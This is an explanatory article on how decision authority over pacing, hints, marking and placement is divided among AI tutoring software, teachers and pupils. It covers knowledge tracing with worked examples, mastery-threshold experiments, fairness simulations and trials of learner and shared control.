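# How much decision authority AI tutors should have over learners

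## What an AI tutor decides, and who else could decide it

An AI tutor is a program that teaches one learner at a time by setting exercises, responding to the answers and adjusting what comes next. Researchers began building such programs in the late 1960s, and schools in some countries now use them routinely. Inge Molenaar reported in the OECD's *Personalisation of learning* (2021) that 45% of Dutch primary schools used one AI tutor, Snappet, for subjects such as arithmetic and spelling.

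Teaching a learner means repeatedly deciding when the learner moves on and what comes next (pacing), how much help to give, what mark the work earns, and which level, course or group the learner belongs in (placement). Teachers used to make all four decisions, but software now makes some of them. Decision authority is the power to make these decisions, as opposed to advising the person who does. People disagree about how much of it software should have, especially when the learner is a minor (under 18 in most countries).

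### Two kinds of tutor

An intelligent tutoring system is software that gives step-by-step practice and adapts it using an explicit model of what the learner knows. The American program Cognitive Tutor, now sold as MATHia, is the usual example. It breaks algebra into small pieces of knowledge and continually estimates how well the pupil has mastered each one. An LLM tutor is built on a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, and converses in ordinary language. Developers of the older systems had to write every explanation and feedback rule by hand. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* that a developer can now create a fluent conversational tutor with a single prompt.

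*Mind the Trust Gap* (Nagashima, Siegrist and colleagues, 2026), a study of German pupils and teachers, describes the older kind of tutoring system as still a dominant form of AI in school teaching and learning. It describes generative AI as mostly a tool that teachers use outside lessons, for planning and writing tests.

*The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* (VanLehn, 2006) gave the field its standard description of these programs, in which every tutoring system behaves as if it ran two loops. The outer loop runs once per task and picks the next task. The inner loop runs once per step within a task. If a pupil types three lines of working to solve 2.34x − 19.01 = 23.44, each line is a step, and after each one the program can mark it, offer a hint or revise its estimate of what the pupil knows. VanLehn keeps the name "intelligent tutoring system" for programs that have an inner loop. Programs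 that only check the final answer and move on are known by an older term, computer-aided instruction.

The outer loop has four common designs. The program can let the learner choose from a menu, follow a fixed sequence, or apply a mastery rule, which keeps the learner on a topic until they meet a set standard. It can also choose tasks by comparing the skills each one needs with the skills the learner seems to have. One product can combine several of these designs. For example, the learner may pick the chapter, while the sections come in a fixed order and a mastery rule governs the exercises within each section. Control over pacing in that product therefore differs between chapters, sections and exercises.

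The on-screen menu can also give the wrong idea of who chooses the problems. Andes, a physics tutor for college students, let them pick any problem. But their instructors emailed them the homework list, so the assigned problems were chosen outside the software, which kept no record of the choice.

The typical LLM tutor in the research literature works in the inner loop, deciding how to help with the task at hand. Adak and colleagues coded 88 studies of LLM tutors and found an explicit teaching policy in 62, but an explicit estimate of the learner's knowledge or state in only 20. The estimate shaped what the tutor did next in only 14 of those. A teacher who thinks the help was wrong may be able to read a transcript, but usually has no estimate of the learner to dispute.

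### One pupil's week

Jonas is an invented twelve-year-old pupil who uses mathematics software at school and for homework. Existing programs do or could easily do everything his software does.

On Monday, a student takes a diagnostic test and an AI tutor sets his starting level. On Tuesday, it gives him another fractions problem when he would have liked to move on to ratios. On Wednesday, he makes two wrong steps in a row and the tutor shows him a hint he did not ask for. VanLehn reports this rule in the Algebra Cognitive Tutor, whereas Andes gave a hint only when the student clicked for one. On Thursday, he solves a homework problem by an unusual but valid method, and the tutor marks it wrong. On Friday, his name appears on a list for remedial class.

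Even marking, which seems to involve the least judgement of a tutor's decisions, depends on what its designers chose in advance to do with steps the program cannot recognise. The Algebra Cognitive Tutor marks such steps wrong, while SQL-Tutor, which teaches database queries, marks them right on the assumption that students sometimes find novel solutions. Jonas's mark on Thursday depends on which approach his tutor's designers took. Human experts also disagree about marking. Instructors at two US Air Force bases could not agree on which steps were correct in Sherlock, a tutor for repairing electronics, because those at one base cared more about time and those at the other cared more about the cost of parts.

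For any such decision, Borchers, Viberg and Kizilcec (2026), in *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?*, propose asking who can choose, veto or override it, who answers for errors, and over what period the consequences unfold, including whether anyone can reverse them. They count learners, educators, families, institutions and AI systems among the possible deciders. Jonas's week looks roughly like this:

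| Decision | Who else could take it | How soon an error would show | How easily someone could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next problem | Jonas, from a menu; his teacher | Within minutes | Very easily: skip the problem |
| Hint | Jonas, by asking or refusing; his teacher | At once if the hint confuses him; after weeks if he has stopped trying without hints | He cannot unsee an answer, but he can try a fresh problem |
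| Mark | His teacher; the school, for marks that count | The same day if somebody checks; otherwise perhaps never | Easily in practice work; with difficulty once it enters a report |
| Starting level | His teacher; his parents together with the school; Jonas, by trying a level out | After weeks | The setting changes in seconds, the missed material does not come back |
| Remedial class | The school, with his teacher and parents | After months, or never | With difficulty: new timetable, new group, lost lessons |

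The program can usually recover from choosing a bad problem, since Jonas's next few answers give it new evidence. It is less likely to correct misplacement, which means putting a learner in a level or course other than the one in which the learner would have done best. If the level is too high, Jonas fails and somebody notices. If it is too low, he gets nearly everything right, and his good scores look like proof that the program placed him correctly, even though no one has seen how he would have scored in the other class.

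Small decisions still need attention, because a rule that issues hints all year may matter even though a single hint is trivial. Borchers and colleagues examine the hint case in detail and argue that it matters because it recurs so often that small differences in when help appears can add up to lasting habits. One of those habits is dependence, which is reliance on help that leaves a learner worse off, or no better, once the help is gone.

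Giving the decision to a person doesn't make it a good one either. According to *Design Implications for Student and Educator Needs in AI-Supported Programming Learning Tools* (2026), students get frustrated when an instructor or a system controls the help and it doesn't match their expectations, while students in full control may feel overwhelmed or game the settings to get something close to the answer. *Balancing Teacher and Student Agency* (2026) discusses Eshel and Kohavi's argument that teachers and students can both have a lot of control at the same time, with the teacher setting the structure and the students making real choices within it.

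(There are further things to decide about Jonas that do not fit under pacing, help, marks or placement. Nagashima and colleagues add two: what data he shares with the system, and which classmates he works with.)

### Four steps of authority

Saying that software "decides" is too coarse. Friday's referral could work in four ways, each giving the software more authority than the one before:

1. The software advises. Jonas's name appears in a report with a reason, and a teacher works out what to do, if anything.
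2. The software acts after approval. It has filled in the referral, which goes nowhere until a teacher signs it.
3. The software acts unless overridden. Jonas changes class on Monday unless somebody stops it. An override is a human's reversal of a decision the software has made.
4. The software acts alone. Jonas changes class, and nobody at the school has a working way to reverse it.

One simple test of how much authority a real system has is what happens when the teacher does nothing. If the software only advises or waits for approval, Jonas stays where he is. Otherwise he moves. Teachers will usually do nothing, because a program that reacts to every line of algebra from 25 or more pupils makes more decisions in a lesson than a teacher could read. People in the field often use "teacher in the loop" for any system in which a teacher or human tutor approves, edits, steers or can reverse what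 the AI does. The term therefore covers both systems that need a teacher's signature on every referral and systems whose decisions a teacher can undo but never has.

Who decides in practice can also differ from who decides officially. Borchers and colleagues note that a prominent hint button, or hints that appear by default after repeated errors, steers pupils towards accepting help, even though they remain free to refuse. Similarly, if a teacher has one minute to approve forty referrals, effective control can shift to the tutor.

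The best-known scale in the field is Molenaar's, which is based on the six levels of automation that engineers use for self-driving cars. At level 0, the teacher controls everything. At level 1, teacher assistance, the software supplies information, for instance on a dashboard of pupils' progress. At level 2, partial automation, it does particular jobs, such as choosing problems, while the teacher monitors all of it. At level 3, conditional automation, it does a wider set of jobs and alerts the teacher when a human needs to step in. Molenaar places Cognitive Tutor at this level in an OECD chapter. At level 4, high automation, the software runs a whole subject area and needs monitoring only in exceptional cases. At level 5, it does so across all subjects and situations.

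Teacher assistance clearly matches software that advises. Partial and conditional automation more or less match software that acts unless overridden, and high and full automation match software that acts alone. No level is specifically for software that acts after approval, though *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* (2026), in its summary of the model, lists approving the system's reactions among the things teachers may do between the two extremes.

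The fit is loose because Molenaar's levels measure both how many tasks the software has taken over and how much control it has over each. A single product can be at more than one level. Molenaar lists Snappet under partial automation for choosing problems and under teacher assistance for its dashboards. When deciding who should have authority, it seems better to grade each decision separately, since a school might be happy to let software choose Jonas's next problem but never his class.

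The levels also divide control only between teacher and technology, so they leave out Jonas and his parents. They cover the lesson itself but not its planning. Topali, Ortega-Arranz and Molenaar (2026) acknowledge this second omission in *Transitioning from general-purpose to educational-oriented Generative AI* and give an example. A teacher sets the assessment criteria and the kind and timing of feedback beforehand, and the AI then comments on pupils' work in real time with no one intervening. They count this as the teacher keeping control of the plan. That is fair, but the teacher controls only the general rules for feedback, and has not read the comment Jonas gets in March under criteria set in September.

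Borrowing a scale from cars that ends in full automation also makes full automation look like the goal. Molenaar does not treat it as one, and says full automation may never be appropriate in education.

### What different kinds of study can show

In a randomised trial, researchers assign pupils, classes or schools at random to different conditions, so a difference in results is likely to come from the conditions. Such trials provide the best evidence on whether a particular way of dividing authority helps or harms learning, but only if authority is what differs between the conditions. A trial comparing an AI tutor with a textbook provides little evidence on whether the tutor or the pupil should choose the problems.

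A log study uses the records software keeps of every click. It can show how often teachers overrode a decision or how often pupils asked for hints, but it is weak evidence of their reasons. If a year of logs contains no overrides, perhaps the software was always right, or the teachers never had time to look, or they could not find the override button. Borchers and colleagues likewise point out that logs do not show whether a pupil felt able to refuse help.

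A validation study compares the software's judgements with another standard, such as a teacher's marks or the pupil's later results. It gives an error rate, which anyone handing over authority should want to know, but it doesn't show whether a person with the power to intervene would catch the errors or add new ones. Case reports describe a single school or exam season where something went wrong. They show that a failure can happen and how everyone missed it, but not how common it is.

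*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, 2026), published by Stanford University's AI Hub for Education on 10 November 2026, is the fullest recent count of the strongest kind of evidence. It includes 52 papers that met its standard for causal evidence, up from 20 in the March edition. Most are randomised trials, and the rest compare carefully matched groups without random assignment. Forty-two papers test tools for students and 12 test tools for teachers or tutors, with two counted in both groups.

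Most of the new studies of student tools took place in colleges and universities, and few in ordinary school lessons. Five were in American schools, compared with none in the March edition, and a few more were in schools in countries such as Germany, Taiwan and Sierra Leone. In some American studies, students were still ahead three days to a week later, but Walker and colleagues found no basis for saying whether gains last beyond that.

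Only a few of the 52 studies vary who decides. In one, Oreopoulos and colleagues assigned nearly 7,000 American pupils in grades 6 to 8 to practise with or without an AI tutor and, separately, to work under a mastery rule or with flexible progression. In another, Rai and colleagues compared hints that the tutor gave unprompted with hints that university students had to request.

Walker and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some studies. They draw mainly on preprints (papers posted ahead of journal publication), and a language model did most of the first screening, so a relevant study could have dropped out before a person saw it. The most important limit for questions of authority is scope. The November update covers only generative AI, and the March edition included just a few tools of other kinds. The count excludes the older trials of Cognitive Tutor and Snappet, programs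 that have been setting pupils' pace for years.

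## How software judges that a pupil is ready to move on

Tutoring software that gives a pupil another fractions problem instead of starting ratios is applying a rule about how much evidence of learning is enough. The simplest rule requires a set number of correct answers in a row. ASSISTments, an American practice platform, has used three. Many other programs use knowledge tracing, which estimates the probability that a pupil has acquired a skill from the pupil's answers. The pupil moves on once that probability passes a set threshold.

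### From answers to a probability

*Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor* describes an early version of knowledge tracing, used in a tutor that helped students write short computer programs. For each of several hundred programming rules, the tutor estimated the probability that the student had learned it, and revised that estimate whenever the student had a chance to use the rule. Corbett and Anderson (1994) gave the standard account in *Knowledge tracing*. The method is now called Bayesian knowledge tracing, after Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Newer methods predict pupils' answers better, but Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery?*, report that the older method is still widely used because teachers can understand its estimates.

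The model assumes that a pupil either knows a skill or doesn't, with nothing in between. It needs four numbers for each skill:

- starting knowledge, the probability that the pupil knew the skill before practising it
- the learning rate, the probability that a pupil who doesn't know it will learn it from one problem
- guess, the probability of a right answer from a pupil who doesn't know it
- slip, the probability of a wrong answer from a pupil who does

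Suppose the program starts with an estimate of 0.30 that Jonas knows fractions, and he gets his first problem right. Of 100 pupils like him, 30 know the skill, and 27 of them will answer correctly if such pupils slip 10% of the time. The other 70 don't know it, and 14 of them will answer correctly if they guess right 20% of the time. So 27 of the 41 right answers come from pupils who know the skill, and the estimate for Jonas rises to 0.66. The program then adds a tenth of the remaining 0.34 to allow for the chance that he learned the skill from the problem itself, which brings the estimate to 0.69.

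If P is the current estimate, the general formulas are:

After a right answer: P × (1 − slip) ÷ [P × (1 − slip) + (1 − P) × guess]

After a wrong answer: P × slip ÷ [P × slip + (1 − P) × (1 − guess)]

Then, in both cases: add (1 − the result) × the learning rate

| Jonas's answer | Estimate before | After weighing the answer | After allowing for learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, right | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
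| Second, right | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Third, right | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Third, wrong instead | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.63 |

The usual threshold is 0.95, so Jonas moves on to ratios after three right answers. If he gets the third one wrong because of a typing mistake, he needs two more right answers and does five problems instead of three.

Developers can fit the four numbers to the answers of earlier pupils or use defaults. Xia, Schmucker and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Mastery Learning by Fast-Forwarding Over-Practice Steps*, give one tutoring platform's standard settings for every skill as 0.25, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. With those numbers, too, a pupil who makes no mistakes passes 0.95 on the third answer, so for that pupil the calculation gives the same result as a rule requiring three correct answers in a row.

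### Two errors and the price of each

A tutor can move Jonas on too early, so that he starts ratios before he knows the fractions he needs for them, or hold him back too long, which wastes his time and probably bores him. With the same evidence, making one error rarer makes the other more common. In the example above, Jonas would move on after two right answers with a threshold of 0.90 and after four with a threshold of 0.99.

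Any threshold therefore implies a judgment about how much worse it is to move a pupil on too early than to give him an unnecessary problem. When the estimate is 0.95, there is one chance in 20 that Jonas isn't ready and 19 chances in 20 that another problem would waste his time. The two risks balance only if moving him on too early is 19 times as bad as giving him one unnecessary problem. At 0.90 the ratio is nine to one, and at 0.98 it is 49 to one. (This is simplified, because another problem also teaches a pupil who isn't ready.) The right ratio can't be worked out from Jonas's answers, because it depends on how heavily the next topic relies on this one, how much time the class has and how badly he takes to repetition. A teacher or curriculum designer can form a view about those things, while the software only applies the threshold someone has set.

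Data can at least show how large the drawbacks of a given threshold are. In *Using a Randomized Experiment to Compare Mastery Learning Thresholds*, Matayoshi, Cosyn and colleagues (2025), who work for the publisher of the mathematics and chemistry program ALEKS, tested two thresholds in that program. Between April 2023 and November 2024, ALEKS randomly applied a stricter threshold to 5% of the topics that students started and a looser one to another 5%. A student who made no mistakes needed three right answers in a row under the stricter threshold and two under the looser one.

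Students spent an average of 6.6 minutes per topic under the stricter standard and 5.1 under the looser one. When the program later tested students on topics they had mastered, the stricter standard mostly raised the share of right answers by less than two percentage points, on a base of about 60% after several weeks. Even this gain may be overstated, because slightly fewer students reached the stricter standard, and those who did were probably a little stronger. Students who began a topic with a wrong answer gained more, over four points at most, though their gain also shrank with time. This is a decent argument for requiring more of pupils who start badly and letting the others move on sooner.

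Zhang and colleagues conclude that having pupils practise until their mastery estimate reaches 0.98 brings benefits beyond those of stopping at 0.95. They studied 543 users of Rori, a mathematics tutor that runs on WhatsApp in seven African countries. Rori had no mastery rule, so pupils finished lessons with a wide range of estimates. Those who finished at 0.98 or above got 83% of the next lesson right, compared with 69% for those between 0.95 and 0.98. The gap fell to about four points once the analysis allowed for differences between pupils and between problems. But nobody assigned these pupils to extra practice, and a pupil who does very well in one lesson may do well in the next for many other reasons. The ALEKS experiment is better evidence, although it measured how well students remembered the old topic, not how well they did on the next one.

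### Practice that pupils no longer need

Cen, Koedinger and Junker looked for wasted practice in the geometry course of Cognitive Tutor. They began with records from 1997, according to LearnLab's own account of the project, *Using learning curves to optimize problem assignment*. Pupils got the area of a rectangle wrong about 12% of the time at first and 8% of the time after 18 rounds of practice. The average pupil had practised it ten times. With trapezoids, the error rate started at 76% and was still 40% at the end, and no pupil got more than six rounds. The tutor was keeping pupils too long on rectangles and moving them on from trapezoids far too early.

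The researchers then changed the tutor's parameters and compared high school students using the new and old versions. Students with the new version saved about 22 minutes, or 12% of their tutoring time. The groups did not differ significantly on a test straight afterwards or on another two weeks later. Matayoshi and colleagues point out that the faster group's average on the later test was slightly lower. The difference could be due to chance, but the study does not rule out a small loss.

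Leaving this decision to teachers might not have saved the time. LearnLab cites a report that teachers wanted more problems even for pupils who were getting through the tutor quickly and making no mistakes. They have some support from psychology. *Practice Makes Perfect*, a column published by the AFT, an American teachers' union, argues that lasting knowledge requires sustained practice beyond the point of mastery. LearnLab agrees that long-term memory needs more practice, but holds that it has to be spread out over time. On that view, the teachers were right to want more problems, but not all in the same week. A tutor can use a mastery rule to decide when a pupil should stop practising a skill for now, but it needs another way to decide when the pupil should return to it.

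Some over-practice comes from how problems are structured rather than from the mastery threshold. Xia and colleagues analysed the records of 164 American pupils in grades 6 to 8 who used an equation-solving tutor. The pupils averaged about 18 steps on simplifying divisions, nearly ten of them after mastery. They averaged only four steps on a harder division skill, which 27% of them mastered. Easy steps recur because so many equations end with them. Even a tutor that estimated mastery perfectly would make pupils repeat these steps, unless it could skip parts of a problem.

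Xia and colleagues tested this on 10,000 simulated pupils. The tutor moved to the next problem once a pupil had mastered every step left in the current one. When the tutor chose problems in its usual way, over-practice fell by about 36% and under-practice barely changed. However, simulated pupils don't get discouraged, and a tutor that removes all the easy steps makes the work harder. Xia and colleagues cite work from the 1970s in which students took less part in computer lessons when they could expect to get fewer than 80% of answers right.

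### Fast learners and slow learners

Corbett and Anderson noticed the fairness problem in 1994. Their above-average students got more exercises than they needed. Their below-average students got even more, but still too few, and did worse on the test than the model predicted. Doroudi and Brunskill quote their report of this in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough* (2019) and use simulations to measure how large the effect could be. They call an outcome fair if both groups end up knowing the same amount, however long it takes.

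Their slow learners had a 5% chance of picking up a skill from each problem and their fast learners had a 30% chance. The two groups were otherwise identical. Doroudi and Brunskill fitted one set of parameters to a mixture of both and got a learning rate of about 10%. They then let various rules decide when each simulated pupil should stop:

| Rule for moving on | Slow learners who had not learned the skill | Fast learners who had not learned it | Average unneeded problems (slow / fast) |
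|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge tracing, one set of parameters | 5.5% | 0.3% | 5.0 / 5.1 |
| Knowledge tracing, correct parameters for each group | 3.0% | 2.0% | 5.6 / 3.3 |
| Three right in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% | 4.4 / 4.4 |
| Five right in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% | 9.9 / 9.8 |

The program can move slow learners on too early because it uses the same learning rate for every pupil. After each answer, right or wrong, it adds some credit for learning. With a rate of 10%, a slow learner gets about twice the credit they should, and a couple of lucky guesses can then be enough to move them on. Fast learners get too little credit, so they rarely move on early.

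Even a 5.5% failure rate on each skill adds up over a course with many skills. If failures on different skills were independent, about two-thirds of the slow learners would miss at least one of 20 skills, compared with about 6% of the fast learners. The gap could be larger in practice, because later skills build on earlier ones.

Still, giving every pupil the same number of problems does much worse. Doroudi and Brunskill would have had to give each pupil an average of about 46 unneeded problems to get the gap between the groups as low as knowledge tracing did. So a school that drops the software and moves the whole class on together isn't protecting its slower pupils.

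Using separate parameters for slow and fast learners nearly closes the gap in this simulation, where pupils learn all at once, as the model assumes. It did not narrow the gap in a second simulation by Doroudi and Brunskill, in which pupils improved gradually. When knowledge tracing with shared parameters declared mastery, slow learners had a 49% chance of getting the next problem right and fast learners a 60% chance. With separate parameters, the figures were 45% and 56%. Neither group had mastered much in either case. The model could explain gradual learning only with a slip rate above 40%, so it treated pupils who still got nearly half their answers wrong as if they knew the skill and were making careless mistakes.

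A different model, which assumes that pupils improve gradually and estimates each pupil's ability and learning rate during practice, brought both groups to about 96%. When Doroudi and Brunskill tried it on the original learners, who learn a skill all at once, nearly all of them learned the skill, but the slow ones each did about 19 problems they didn't need.

No one knows which kind of simulated pupil Jonas resembles, and the size of these gaps depends on learning rates that the researchers chose. Experiments with real students provide some confirmation, though. Even after Corbett and Anderson adjusted the parameters for each student, the weaker students in later experiments scored lower on the final test, although the model predicted that nearly all of them had mastered the material.

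### What a record of right and wrong answers leaves out

According to *KT Learning Lab 1*, a set of teaching notes on knowledge tracing, the standard method counts only the first attempt at each item and usually treats a request for help as a wrong answer. A careful pupil who checks a hint before answering therefore usually loses as much credit as one who doesn't know the answer.

Jonas's estimate rises to 0.98 whether he works out three answers or copies them from a friend, and it falls whether he gets three wrong because he is tired or because he never understood fractions. The software records a misread question, a typing mistake and a firm belief that you add fractions by adding the tops and the bottoms as "wrong", though each calls for a different response. None of the four parameters accounts for forgetting. Somebody also has to decide what counts as one skill, and Adak and colleagues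 warn that a wrong or overly coarse list of skills produces estimates that are consistent with each other but educationally wrong.

One recent simulation includes some of this hidden detail. In *Evaluating Adaptive Personalization of Educational Readings with Simulated Learners*, Woo, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave simulated students misconceptions as well as gaps in their knowledge, and let the tutor see only their answers. Choosing readings based on the tutor's estimates helped in computer science, had an uncertain benefit in chemistry, and made no difference or did slight harm in biology. The researchers set the simulation's parameters by judgement, so the ranking of subjects probably means little for real classes. Still, the mixed results are a warning that adapting to an estimate isn't automatically better than not adapting.

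A teacher who saw Jonas copying, or who knows he slept badly, has evidence that the software's estimate doesn't include. That is a good reason to let teachers override a pacing decision, whether to move a pupil on or hold him back. Overrides also matter for pupils who never reach the threshold, because the program may respond only by giving them more problems.

### Estimates from language models

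A language model can read a pupil's working and explanations, so it could pick up much of what knowledge tracing misses. But the evidence so far is discouraging for language models used on their own. In *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate*, Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues (2026) gave both kinds of model the earlier answers of 1,600 pupils and asked them to predict whether each pupil would get the next question right. Three specialised tracing models were correct 72% to 73% of the time. GPT-4o mini was correct 59% of the time, Qwen2.5-7B 65%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 66.5%, the same as a rule that ignored the individual pupil.

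These language models were small, well behind the leading ones even when the paper came out in March 2026, and they could answer only yes or no. They were also given records of right and wrong answers, not the pupils' working, which is where a language model ought to have the advantage. The result is a fair warning about cheap models, but it is little evidence of what the strongest current ones could do with a full transcript. The specialised models beat the rule that ignored the pupil by only about six points. Guesses and slips limit how well anyone can predict a single answer, so this small margin doesn't show how often their mastery decisions are wrong, but it is a reason not to treat an estimate of 0.95 as a fact about a child.

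To pace a pupil well, software also needs an estimate of mastery that changes sensibly after each answer. *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a widely used language model with a neural-network version of knowledge tracing. The tracing model was better at predicting which answers would be right, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Extra training on pupils' data, which took nearly 198 hours of computing, improved the language model but left it about 6% behind. The language model's errors were larger early in a pupil's sequence of answers, when a tutor has the least other evidence. Its estimates of mastery were also unstable, and some moved in the wrong direction. Software that relied on such estimates could move a pupil on one day and send them back the next, for no reason the pupil or teacher could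 find.

An accurate estimate helps only if the tutor's replies depend on it. Hooshyar and colleagues describe an experiment in which Borchers and Shou took 75 situations from a real tutoring system and compared three language models' replies after removing one piece of information at a time, such as the pupil's wrong steps or the skills involved. Only removing the wrong steps made a detectable difference to the replies.

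Combining language models with knowledge tracing seems more promising than choosing between them. Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite work by Scarlatos and colleagues in which hybrids of the two estimated pupils' knowledge from tutoring conversations better than tracing alone. In Bhattacharyya and colleagues' own most accurate model, a language model converted the text of questions and common misconceptions into numbers beforehand, and a small tracing model made the predictions about pupils.

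## Experiments on who sets the pace and order of practice

Pupils who use intelligent tutoring systems usually learn more than pupils who don't. VanLehn (2011), in *The Relative Effectiveness of Human Tutoring, Intelligent Tutoring Systems, and Other Tutoring Systems*, found that programs that respond to each step of a pupil's work produced an average gain of 0.76 standard deviations (SD), close to the 0.79 SD for human tutors. A gain of 0.76 SD would lift a pupil from the middle of a class to about the top quarter. Kulik and Fletcher (2016), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, found a median gain of 0.66 SD across 50 evaluations, but the average gain on standardised tests was only about 0.13 SD. Most of the large gains came on tests that closely matched what the software taught.

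The best-known school trial tested Cognitive Tutor's algebra course. Pane, Griffin and colleagues (2014), in *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at Scale*, randomly assigned schools to use the course or keep what they already taught. High schools had no significant gain in their first year with the program and a gain of about 0.20 SD in their second. Younger pupils showed no significant effect. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, give the trial's size as 18,700 high school pupils and 6,800 younger pupils.

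None of this shows who should decide what a pupil practises. Schools that adopted Cognitive Tutor also got new course materials and training for their teachers, and the program marked every step and gave hints. If pupils in those schools learned more algebra, any of these could be the reason. Chung and colleagues found similar problems in many other trials of adaptive programs. Where adapting seemed to help, teachers had often received extra support, or the program had outperformed only a random order of problems, or the researchers had measured speed or completion instead of learning.

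### Letting learners control the program

*Updated Meta-Analysis of Learner Control Within Educational Technology* (Karich, Burns and Maki, 2014) pooled 18 studies that compared learner control with program control. Across 3,618 learners, the average advantage of learner control was 0.05 SD, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A summary for German teachers, Clearinghouse Unterricht's *Ist Lernsoftware wirklich effektiver, wenn SchülerInnen den Lernprozess selbst in die Hand nehmen?* (2017), gives the figures by subject: −0.03 in mathematics, 0.00 in science, −0.08 in computing, and 0.42 in social studies and history, though the last figure comes from only two studies. An older review of research from the Apple II era, *A Meta-Analysis of Learner Control In Computer-Based Learning Environments*, found an average effect of −0.04 SD.

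Nobody can promise that Jonas will learn more mathematics by running his own practice than by handing it over, or the reverse. If test scores don't favour either arrangement, other considerations carry more weight, such as whether pupils stay motivated or get any practice at making choices. Kurtz (2014), in *Review Casts Doubt on Importance of Learner Control in Computerized Instruction*, reports that learner control had a relatively larger effect on behaviour, such as time on task, than on academic results.

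An average near zero can also result from large effects in opposite directions. Karich, Burns and Maki counted a program as learner-controlled if the learner decided at least one of several things, including the pace, the order of the work, the number of exercises and the frequency of quizzes. A pupil who skips an explanation they already understand and a pupil who avoids every quiz would both count as exercising control. Only eight of the 18 studies included school-age pupils, so the evidence on minors is even more limited.

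One of the 18, by Kopcha and Sullivan, suggests that whether pupils gain from controlling their practice may depend on how much they already know. Fifth and sixth graders practised adding and subtracting positive and negative whole numbers with a program that had two versions, only one of which let them skip examples and exercises. According to Clearinghouse Unterricht, pupils who already knew a lot were better at judging which version would help them than those who knew little, who learned most when they could not skip.

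Doroudi and Brunskill's simulations showed that slower learners already tend to get too little practice under a standard mastery rule. Letting every pupil skip freely could make that worse. A program could instead let pupils skip once they have shown some command of a topic, which gives more freedom to those more likely to use it well. But pupils who start out behind would then get less practice at choosing.

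### A shortlist from the software, a choice by the learner

In *Shared Control Over Task Selection*, Corbalan, van Merriënboer and Kicken describe what they call the self-directed learning paradox. Learners need to choose their own tasks to become good at choosing, but they need to be good at it already to choose suitable tasks. To address this, they propose shared control, in which the software preselects suitable tasks and the learner picks one.

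Corbalan, Kester and Van Merriënboer's *Towards a personalized task selection model with shared instructional control* describes a program that shortlists tasks based on the learner's scores and mental effort. Effort matters because two learners with the same score may not be equally ready for a harder task. If one found the last task easy and the other barely managed it, they should probably see different shortlists.

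*Selecting Learning Tasks* (Corbalan, Kester and Van Merriënboer, 2008) reports an experiment with health sciences students. Unlike most trials, it varied whether the tasks adapted to the student separately from whether the student or the program made the final choice. Adapting the tasks made learning more efficient, meaning students got better results for less effort. Letting students make the final choice raised their involvement, a measure that combines results with the effort they put into learning. These students were adults, however, and a twelve-year-old may choose differently.

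Salden, Paas and van Merriënboer (2006) compared ways of choosing tasks in computer-based training for air traffic control. One method used the trainee's efficiency and another used the trainee's preference. Other trainees followed a sequence made for someone else. Personalised sequences had some advantage over those made for someone else, but choosing by efficiency did no better than choosing by preference. A trainee's preference may therefore be good enough, at least for adults with some idea of what they need.

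*AI in Education needs interpretable machine learning* (2018) describes an intelligent tutoring system by Long and Aleven that shows students its estimates of their skills as a row of bars (an open learner model). Students assess their own knowledge, compare it with the bars, and share the choice of the next problem with the system. Students who used the learner model learned significantly more. This offers some support for shared control, but the students also practised self-assessment, which could explain the gain on its own.

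Under shared control, the software still has considerable authority because the learner can choose only from the problems it lists. If its estimate of Jonas's ability is too low, all three problems it offers him will be too easy. A button for requesting a harder problem would be a simple fix, and the software could treat his use of it as a sign that its estimate might be wrong.

### The Taipei trial

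Chung and colleagues ran the largest experiment combining an LLM tutor with software that chooses the order of practice. Their five-month Python programming course took place in ten high schools in Taipei and ended in June 2025. Students watched recorded lectures and then worked through practice problems, while their teachers only supervised. Every student had the same problem bank and the same chatbot, with guardrails meant to make it offer hints and withhold the answer.

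A random half of the students got problems in a fixed order from easy to hard within each topic. For the other half, software chose the difficulty of the next problem. All students had to solve each problem before seeing another. Both groups usually had to complete 15 problems per topic, including at least two medium, two hard and two very hard ones.

Ordinary knowledge tracing would have worked badly here. Students rarely got a program right on the first try, often because of a typo, so almost all first attempts would have counted as failures. Eventual success wasn't informative either, because students couldn't move on without it. The researchers instead estimated how many serious attempts a student would need, and used a language model to count them from the code.

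The software worked in a loop:

1. It started each topic with a collection of learner profiles from earlier data. Each profile specified how many attempts a student needed at first, how few they would need after plenty of practice, and how fast they improved. A prediction model used the student's earlier work, including conversations with the chatbot, to judge whether this student was likely to be a fast or slow learner, and weighted the profiles to match.
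2. It considered each of the four difficulty levels for the next problem. For each one, it simulated the next ten problems 50 times and scored how well their difficulty suited the simulated student. It then chose the level with the best average total.
3. The student solved the problem, with as many tries as needed. The language model counted the serious attempts and ignored changes that only fixed typing or layout.
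4. The software gave more weight to profiles that had predicted the count well, and went back to the second step.

The last step reweights the profiles using Bayes' rule again. Suppose two profiles start equally likely, and one predicts three attempts while the other predicts eight. If the student takes four, the first profile's probability rises from 50% to about 75%.

The model also needs an assumption about how practice changes a student. Let E be the expected number of serious attempts on a standard problem, F the lowest number the student will reach with practice, r the student's learning rate, and d the difficulty, from 0 for easy to 3 for very hard. After each problem:

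new E = F + (E − F) × e^(−r × (1.2 + d))

Each problem closes part of the gap between E and F, and closes more if the student learns fast or the problem is hard. The researchers decided that a student should get easy problems until the gap had shrunk to 60% of its original size, then medium ones until 40%, hard ones until 20%, and very hard ones after that. Under these rules, the fastest learner the model allows (r = 0.5) would be ready for very hard problems after one easy and one medium problem. The slowest (r = 0.1) would first need five easy, two medium and two hard problems.

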